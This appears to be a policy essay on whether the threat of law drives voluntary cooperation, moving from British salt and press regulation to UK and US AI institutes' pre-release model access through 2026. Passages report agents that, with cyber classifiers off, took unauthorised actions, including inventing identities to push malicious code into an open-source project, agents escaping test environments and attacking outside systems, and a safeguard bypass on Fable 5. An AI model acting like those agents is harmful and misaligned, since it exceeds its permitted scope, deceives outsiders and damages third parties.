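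### Salt in British food

The British government loosened its supervision of a voluntary salt-reduction scheme partway through, and researchers measured what happened next. In 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a public body, set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 grams by 2010. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and "Regulatory Scaffolding"* describes how the agency consulted the food industry and in 2006 published targets for 85 types of food. Companies were free to ignore the targets, but the agency would know if they did, because it tracked salt levels in products through a database. It also tested people's urine in repeated national surveys. Between 2004 and 2011, manufacturers cut the salt in breakfast cereals by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%.

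In 2011 the government replaced this arrangement in England with the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership that gave food companies more freedom to set their own targets and monitor their own progress. *Quantifying the impact of the Public Health Responsibility Deal on salt intake* (Laverty, Kypridemos and colleagues, 2019) compared the trend in salt intake before and after the change, a method called interrupted time series analysis. The study measured intake from urine that people collected over 24 hours, which is the best available method.

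| | Yearly fall in salt intake, 2003–2010 | Yearly fall after the Deal began in 2011 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.20 g a day | 0.11 g a day | 45% |
| Women | 0.12 g a day | 0.07 g a day | 42% |

By 2018, a slowdown of this size would leave the average man eating about 0.6 grams more salt a day than if the earlier trend had continued. Laverty and colleagues used a computer model of the English population to estimate that this difference had caused about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer. The estimate for cardiovascular cases ranged from 6,700 to 13,000.

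The earlier trend seems sound. *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* (Millett, Laverty and colleagues, 2012) used a different survey and single urine samples, and found that daily salt intake fell by 0.175 grams a year between 2003 and 2007. That is between the later figures for men and women. Some of the same researchers worked on both studies, using separate data.

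It is harder to know what would have happened without the Deal. Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* pointed out that the surveys had small samples and tested different people each time. Alun Hughes of University College London thought it plausible that the old trend would have continued, but said nobody can verify this. Tom Sanders of King's College London suggested many people's dislike of unsalted food as another reason for the slowdown. Manufacturers presumably made the easiest cuts first, and salt intake couldn't have kept falling at the same rate forever under any policy.

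Even if the Deal caused the slowdown, the case is only indirect evidence about threats, because the government had no salt law to withdraw and the scheme was voluntary both before and after 2011. The Deal changed who set the targets and who checked them. Food companies could reasonably have taken the new partnership as a sign that ministers had no plans to legislate, but Laverty and colleagues didn't measure what companies believed. They conclude, in the published version, that partnerships without robust and independent targets, monitoring and enforcement are unlikely to produce the best results.

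No one knows how a compulsory scheme would have done, either. Kypridemos, Guzman-Castillo and colleagues (2017), in *Estimated reductions in cardiovascular and gastric cancer disease burden through salt policies*, modelled additional legislation but assumed that it would make intake fall faster. Their model therefore estimates the health benefits of a faster fall but doesn't test whether a law would achieve one. Britain still hasn't tried a compulsory scheme. Its current programme has 108 targets for different categories of food and remains voluntary, according to Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*.

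### The British press after the Leveson inquiry

Companies in the salt case took part and then slowed down. British newspapers mostly refused to join the official scheme, although Parliament had already passed a law to penalise them for staying out.

The law followed a scandal in which journalists had hacked the phones of celebrities and a murdered schoolgirl. In 2012 a public inquiry led by the judge Brian Leveson recommended that the press regulate itself through an independent body, with an official check on whether that body was good enough. A Royal Charter created the Press Recognition Panel in 2014 to carry out the check. Publishers could set up or join any regulator they liked, and a regulator could apply to the panel for approval.

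Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 put pressure on newspapers to join an approved regulator. A newspaper that had not joined could have to pay both sides' legal costs if it was sued, even if it won, while one that had joined would be protected. In Parallel Parliament's *Media Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2023), a member of Parliament described the section as one of the main incentives to join, though "not a particularly well-drafted piece of legislation". The section was a statutory backstop that a minister could have activated without another vote on a bill, because the Act let ministers decide when it would take effect.

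No minister ever did. The industry meanwhile set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which did not apply for approval. A smaller regulator, Impress, applied and got it. According to the UK government's *Annex B S40 Assessment of Impacts*, Impress mainly represented small independent publications, and most established publishers either chose IPSO or regulated themselves. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* reports that Impress then covered 109 publishers with 193 titles, none of them major, while IPSO covered 93 publishers with more than 2,600.

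Section 40 therefore failed to make the large publishers join, but the reason is less clear. The penalty in the previous section's inequality could have been very expensive, and opponents treated it as serious. The Conservative peer Guy Black said that it would "hold a gun to the head" of the press. But publishers may have thought that no minister would bring Section 40 into force. Ministers depend on newspapers for coverage, and newspapers can campaign against a law in their own pages, so they are unusually well placed to reduce the chance of one.

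But publishers may also have been unwilling to join at any likely level of threat. Many objected on principle to a regulator that needed official approval, and they distrusted Impress, the only one available. MediaWrites, a media law blog, notes that critics accused the head of Impress of biased tweets, and that a trust associated with Max Mosley, a critic of press practices, guaranteed its funding. This is one industry, with no comparable group of publishers free from the penalty, so nobody can say how much of the refusal came from a weak threat and how much from dislike of Impress.

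The threat may still have led the industry to reform itself, though less than Leveson wanted. IPSO began work in 2014, the year after Parliament passed section 40, and had an interest in showing that it was independent enough to make the penalty unnecessary. When the government announced in March 2018 that it would seek repeal, IPSO welcomed the decision and said that the minister had recognised its "significant steps" towards independence. If the threat did prompt those steps, the industry acted like the firms in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, which make just enough effort of their own to weaken the case for a law. The Press Recognition Panel maintains in its *Annual Recognition Report* (2025) that IPSO does not meet the standards of independence, impartiality or effectiveness that approval requires.

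Repeal of section 40 took another six years. The UK government said in its *Media Bill supporting documents* that the section could have a chilling effect on press freedom, and in May 2024 the Committee to Protect Journalists and nine other organisations urged the government to hurry the repeal (CPJ, 2024). Some peers objected, and Press Gazette reported a complaint that repeal was the result of a "wicked" deal with newspaper owners. The UK Parliament's *Media Act 2024* (2024) abolished the section that year. In February 2025 every national title was still outside the approved system.

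Repeal changed little, because the threat had lost most of its force long before. From March 2018, the government's stated policy was to abolish the penalty. Section 40 was still on the statute book in 2020, but a publisher deciding then whether to join Impress had no reason to expect ministers to use it.

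## What happened to the British institute's access while the promised AI law was delayed?

Since 2024 British ministers have promised a law on frontier AI, postponed it, and said they might still want one, but by December 2026 they had not introduced it. According to the public record, AISI's access mostly grew during this period. If developers had cooperated mainly because they feared the law, that access should have shrunk as the law became less likely.

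### The law that Labour promised

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute but did not want a law to go with it. Shortly before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it didn't yet fully understand. In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee confirmed in *Governance of AI* that the government was keeping to this approach. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, such as safety and transparency, in their own sectors.

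With an election approaching, the committee advised the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and developers' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. The shadow of hierarchy depends on the same bargain, in which developers cooperate voluntarily to avoid legislation, but the committee could only recommend this approach.

Labour went further in February 2024, when Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing arrangements with a statutory code. The party's manifesto in June promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour was more cautious after it won the election. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative plans, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but listed no AI bill.

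Kyle, by then the minister responsible, said in November 2024 that a bill would come within about a year. It would make the developers' testing commitments legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict regulation, points out that the government's response to the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review of AI policy, also included a promise to make AISI a statutory body.

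The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay close to the new Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright, and that this would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. That session opened in May 2026, still without an AI bill. Lawyers writing for Mondaq don't expect another King's Speech before late 2027.

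A government can introduce a bill between King's Speeches and might do so after a serious accident. Otherwise, a developer in December 2026 could reasonably expect any British testing law to take effect in 2028 or later. In November 2024, Kyle had spoken as though Parliament would have the bill by the end of 2025.

### How Burnham's government has talked about legislation

Andy Burnham inherited the unfulfilled promise of an AI law in July 2026. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has left open the possibility of a law without saying what would make him propose one. He told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). When Reuters asked him in August about compulsory testing before release, he replied that if regulation came to seem useful,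 "of course, we will look at it", according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation* (2026). He also called Britain's early access to models "really, really unique", shared only with the United States.

This was a very mild threat to legislate. Developers learned that Narayan hadn't ruled out a law, but he gave no date for one and didn't say what conduct would lead to it. He also sounded pleased with the voluntary arrangement, which gave developers some reason to think that continuing it would be enough.

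Pressure for a law rose in September, after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government replied that this was not the right approach.

The ban they supported was a private member's bill, which is introduced by an individual MP or peer rather than the government. ControlAI drafted it and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. According to a second legal commentary on Mondaq (2026), the bill would prohibit any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it could neutralise or get around the human authorities. It would also require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into building such a system.

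The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, for 13 November. Few private members' bills become law, and those without government support usually run out of time. This one had not become law by December 2026. Its main effect on developers is probably indirect, because ministers can infer from the 70 signatures that a milder bill would have support in Parliament.

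At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated English law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but it may train on material it owns or has licensed. In any case, the models AISI most wants to test come from American companies, which can train them elsewhere.

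Two weeks later, in a speech on 12 October, Narayan sounded firmer. He said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. The speech came with plans to strengthen a cyber security bill already before Parliament. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, noted that ministers had promised only to consider, explore or look at the measures. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

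Parliament's human rights committee had recommended a dedicated AI bill, a statutory oversight body and a statutory basis for AISI. In November, ministers committed to none of these and said they would keep the existing framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The same month, another committee asked for an AI safety bill in the next session.

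This position did not change when Burnham warned MPs on 30 November that AI might outpace human control. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. 10 Downing Street's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, promises a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and new international standards drafted by AISI, but no AI bill. The Straits Times reports that Burnham hopes to secure the agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, though he conceded that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit that November.

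### Would the cyber security bill give AISI access?

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only government legislation that might apply to AI developers. It updates the security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

On 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI-related security incidents happen and preventing a recurrence. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation (rules made under powers in an act) after consulting industry. Polo's remark that there was no new power came a week before the amendment, so it doesn't take the clause into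 account, but her worry about vague commitments applies to the clause too.

Commentators disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She reasons that if an energy company relies on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service and so fall within the bill.

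Miller describes something much narrower in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the broadcaster LBC. He says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her.

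Both writers are arguing a case. Smith thinks the clause needed more scrutiny, and Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, wants tougher rules. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, may be a better guide. MPs agreed the report three weeks after the government tabled its amendment, and it still lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among the gaps in British law. Even on Smith's reading, ministers would hold the powers, which would depend on a link between the developer and a British essential service. An unreleased model has no customers yet, so AISI could hardly rely on the clause to see one before launch.

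The government has also rejected a stronger proposal from members of the House of Lords for a "last resort" power to shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened catastrophe. The Cabinet Office answered that Britain could not "simply turn AI off". The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). At the end of the month, Downing Street still said the government would pass the bill.

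The clause may matter most to developers because it shows how a law could come about. Ministers who don't want to spend a year on an AI bill can add a power to a bill already going through Parliament, and extend it later by regulation. This makes a threat of legislation harder to discount, because ministers could act on it sooner.

### What did developers give AISI, and when?

In June 2023, before the institute existed in its present form, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models. At Bletchley that November, a larger group that also included Meta and Microsoft backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. The plan set no deadline and didn't define access, so a company could follow it by letting officials use a nearly finished model for an afternoon.

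Five months later, in April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given AISI their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. The institute's *Fourth progress report* is consistent with this account. It shows that AISI's first published tests, which it ran that same month, used models that were already public. The tests covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously.

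This doesn't prove that the companies had refused. AISI had only just passed 30 technical researchers and was still building its tools, and results on public models are easier to publish. But a week before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide adequate assurance that AI systems were safe. It called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach.

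The first clear case of early access came in June 2024, when Anthropic announced that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. AISI passed its results to the American institute. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share model access, and they went on to test an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They published reports on both, covering biology, cyber attacks and software development, and cautioned that they had had limited time for the tests.

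Access became more uneven in 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model and its tests, reported that both institutes had jointly tested it before its release in May. Google told Time magazine that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did in March. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promises. Google said it was honouring its commitments. When it launched Gemini 3 in November, it named AISI among the bodies that had received early access.

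The institute's access deepened during the delay. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI reported in autumn 2025 that they were working with both institutes to find weaknesses in their safeguards, and AISI referred to "deep system access". OpenAI said that it had shown AISI's testers internal safety policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor its products for misuse. Seeing how a safeguard reaches its decisions lets testers look for weak points directly instead of guessing from refusals, as an ordinary customer must. In return, the developers got free testing from expert attackers.

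By July 2026, according to Narayan's evidence to Parliament, AISI was receiving early access to the recent core frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month it ran tests that depended on exceptional cooperation. It gave agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, eWeek reports. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

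These results were unflattering, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's model. Granting this kind of access therefore puts a company at a disadvantage, as the bargaining models assume. In September AISI lost its early access for 17 days after the White House asked American developers to hold back new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that this episode is evidence that the institute can't count on such access. By mid-October it was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

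Meta, Microsoft and xAI are missing from most of this account. All three were at Bletchley, but Narayan named only Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI in July. The other three may have shared models without publicity, AISI may have had less interest in them, or they may have declined.

### Did access fall as the bill slipped?

| Period | How likely a binding UK law looked | What access AISI obtained |
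|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 – May 2024 | Sunak declines to rush; Labour, far ahead in the polls, promises a statutory code | Companies back testing in principle; AISI's published tests use public models |
| June – Dec 2024 | Labour wins the election and promises a bill within about a year | Early access to two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to o1 |
| 2025 | Ministers postpone the bill twice | Early access to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3, late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro; inside view of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards |
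| Jan – Aug 2026 | A new session opens without a bill; Narayan doesn't rule one out | Early access to the main models of three developers; tests with cyber classifiers off |
| Sept – Dec 2026 | Ministers decline to commit to an AI bill but add an AI clause to the cyber bill | 17-day interruption, then early access again |

The second half of 2024 fits the theory well. A binding law looked more likely than at any time before or since, and AISI got its first documented tests of unreleased models. But Anthropic's first test must have been under way when Labour published its manifesto, because the company announced the results only a week later. Anthropic may have anticipated a Labour victory, which polls had indicated for more than a year. If so, a law was already a considerable prospect in April 2024, when developers were giving AISI very little access.

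After 2024 the bill was delayed by a year, then by another, while the companies that mattered most to AISI gave it more access. Google delivered Gemini 2.5 Pro late, a month after the first reports that the bill would be postponed, but it supplied its next major model early, when the bill was even further away. Google's cooperation therefore did not simply rise and fall with the chance of a British law.

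The prospect of a law may still have affected access. AISI was growing, and its tests were becoming more useful to the companies. The models were also becoming more dangerous, which gave developers more to fear from releasing them untested. Either change could have raised access by more than the fading threat reduced it. With a firm bill in 2025, AISI might have had Gemini 2.5 Pro on time and Meta's models as well. Nobody can measure the difference, because there is no otherwise identical country that kept the promise to legislate.

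The access column is also less reliable than the other. A test usually becomes public when AISI or the developer chooses to announce it, and a refusal may leave no trace, so a rise in published tests could partly reflect more publicity. The documents are fairly informative about how deep the access went, particularly whether testers worked with the safeguards on, but they rarely show how many days the testers had. Most of the agreements, which would clear up some of these uncertainties, are unpublished.

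The theory depends on how likely developers thought a law was, but the record covers only what ministers said and when. Companies with lobbyists in Westminster may have stopped expecting the bill months before newspapers reported a delay, or they may have kept expecting it long after.

### Can an unfinished bill work better than a finished one?

The delay may help explain why AISI kept its access, because an unfinished bill could give developers a reason to cooperate that a finished one would remove. Developers release new models several times a year and decide each time whether to give AISI access. While ministers are still deciding whether to legislate, any refusal could persuade them to do so.

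Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer loses 0.5 units of value from each test, that refusing one test would raise the chance of a law by 0.05, and that the developer would lose 20 units under the law. Agreeing to the test avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, which is more than the 0.5 lost from the test, so the developer agrees. The same calculation applies to the next model. Once Parliament passes the law, refusing a test can no longer make it more likely, so on this account the developer has no reason to give AISI anything beyond what the act requires. If the act guaranteed two weeks with a finished model, AISI might get only those two weeks, with the classifiers on.

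Companies also have an incentive to shape a law's contents only while its text is undecided. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a narrow bill that builds on developers' existing voluntary commitments and leaves technical details, including the rules on model access, to expert bodies. Under such a bill, the rules would probably start from current practice. A company that has worked out a tolerable routine with AISI therefore has an interest in seeing it adopted, and it could hardly recommend a routine it had refused to follow.

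A delayed threat does eventually lose its force, as publishers found with section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act. How quickly depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows. With a discount rate of 20% a year, the developer in this example would cooperate as long as the law was no more than about 3.8 years away. For the developer in the earlier example, which spent 2 to save 3, the limit would be a little over two years. A British law in 2028 or 2029 is close enough to keep the first of these developers cooperating, but could be too far off for the second. This reading fits what happened in Britain, but it could have been made to fit a collapse in access almost as easily.

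A stricter test would be whether developers cut back their voluntary cooperation after a government passed a law or convincingly gave up on passing one. Britain has done neither. The autumn of 2026 might have shown whether developers cooperate more when ministers start talking about legislation again, but the White House's request to withhold models came partway through that autumn and outweighed any such effect.

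Some developers may not see the bill as a threat. Burnham told MPs that his November statement had come partly from conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, in which he heard that "intervention is needed", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept Burnham's principles. Under AISI's present arrangements, a company can sincerely want governments to intervene and still decide for itself what an evaluator may publish.

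## What happened in the United States after binding federal rules were abandoned?

The United States had a binding rule on frontier AI for almost fifteen months, while Britain never had one. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. According to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), the order required developers of AI systems that posed serious risks, for instance to national security or public health, to share their safety test results with the government before release. Developers of the most powerful models also had to report their plans and cybersecurity measures, according to SC Media. Biden's legal basis for imposing these duties on private companies was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

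This duty covered information about models but gave the US institute no right to test them. The access agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 were separate and voluntary. Still, the order showed developers that a president could regulate them without waiting for Congress.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration gave developers little reason to expect a replacement. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would scrap a Biden-era rule on AI exports because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute a month later, he complained about regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's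 Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Some states were writing their own AI laws, but a federal law seemed unlikely.

### Did the agreements survive?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic withdrew from its agreement with the centre in 2025, and the joint tests of Claude Opus 4 and of both companies' safeguards took place that year. The agreements were still in place in 2026, when CAISI renegotiated them. If developers had cooperated only because they feared a federal law, the two companies would probably have withdrawn or quietly given the centre less.

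The public evidence is too limited to rule out a smaller decline. NIST gives only a running total of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether testing slowed in 2025. Neither the old terms nor the new ones have been published, and the renegotiation could have narrowed them.

Even so, threats do not easily explain what happened in 2025. The White House was hostile to regulation, so the president, like Congress, posed little threat, yet two developers kept cooperating. The other three large developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, had no announced agreement with the centre during this time.

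### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, a dispute over military contracts showed how badly the executive branch could hurt a developer under existing law. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

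On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's contractors and their partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government usually reserves the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

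The Pentagon invoked two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley. The courts disagreed:

| Law | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the Defense Department's supply chain | Federal district court in California | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 |
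| 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on federal purchasing | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

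The appeals court was interpreting a different statute, and the majority thought Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes them as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse work the military considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

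The dispute had nothing to do with pre-deployment testing, and Anthropic renegotiated its agreement with CAISI while it was suing another part of the same government. But other developers also train restrictions into their models, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any of them that sells to the military. Developers therefore had reason to think that angering this administration was riskier than they had assumed.

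### Why did three more companies sign in May 2026?

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected companies so they could strengthen their defences first. Officials in Washington worried that such models could be misused, and on 4 May news outlets reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the next day.

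This looks like an effect of the shadow of hierarchy, since companies that had gone years without an agreement signed as soon as compulsion became a real possibility. They may also have hoped that a working voluntary scheme would make a mandatory one look unnecessary, much as firms in Fleckinger and Glachant's model clean up early to weaken the case for a law.

But companies don't usually negotiate an agreement with a government in one day, so the talks must have begun before the news reports. The companies could have heard about the plan earlier through their own contacts. Or they may have concluded from Mythos, as officials did, that models now needed expert testing before release. Mythos prompted the threat and also gave the companies their best reason to cooperate without one, so the timing doesn't show which led them to sign. The timing is better evidence that the threat made them sign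 sooner than that they would have refused without it.

CAISI was in a poor position to make threats that spring in any case. Its new director, Collin Burns, had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up Anthropic shares to take the job, but he lost it after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic.

### The order of June 2026

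The administration was divided over how far to go. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June.

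Tech Policy Press points out that the May draft had already ruled out a mandatory version, and that the final text did too. In the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Executive Order 14409 instead invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models.

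Trump's order ruled out a new licensing scheme, so he had apparently given up the threat that preceded the May agreements. But another clause preserves every power that existing laws give government departments, including some that could stop a company from selling a model.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden told clients that the voluntary scheme could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or the review is too short, and suggests that Congress consider whether to require testing.

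### How the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred every foreign national from both models. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

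The government has not published the directive or its legal basis. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. That act lets the Commerce Department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) relays an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that also describes a licence requirement from Commerce's export bureau.

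According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The government has given no detailed account, so outsiders can't check whether officials knew of something more serious.

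Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. A company normally needs no approval to release an AI model in the United States.

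Anthropic also announced new commitments to the government on the day the restrictions ended. It promised expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security and to their safeguards, technical staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the tests. CAISI can only ask for these kinds of access. Anthropic says the commitments partly continue existing work, but the 18 days of export controls very likely influenced them.

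Anthropic had worked with the US government and AISI, among others, to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the order still came three days after release. This is more troubling for a testing institute, because in Halfteck's game a threat works only if the firm believes that complying will spare it the penalty.

### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. According to one of its unnamed sources, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested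 and approved the model.

The officials cited no legal power in public, and OpenAI called its decision voluntary. On 26 June, the company began a limited preview, sharing customers' names with the government and receiving feedback on them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI also said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default". DW, citing Axios, reports that the White House cleared a general release in July after technical testing and talks with OpenAI's executives.

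Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab said officials were "repurposing existing legal authorities" to create a backdoor licensing regime. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system "informal" and complained that it had no consistent rules.

The request to OpenAI came two weeks after the same administration made Anthropic withdraw its best models, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have treated it as an ordinary favour. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the government on this release since before the Anthropic order. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay anyway, to avoid launching a model that officials considered dangerous.

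OpenAI's experience also gives developers a reason to tell the government less. The company says it showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do, and that the government then asked it to limit the launch. A company that had shared less might have released the model on time.

### The hidden framework and the September accord

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the voluntary testing framework that Trump requested in June. It did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework covers models' hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

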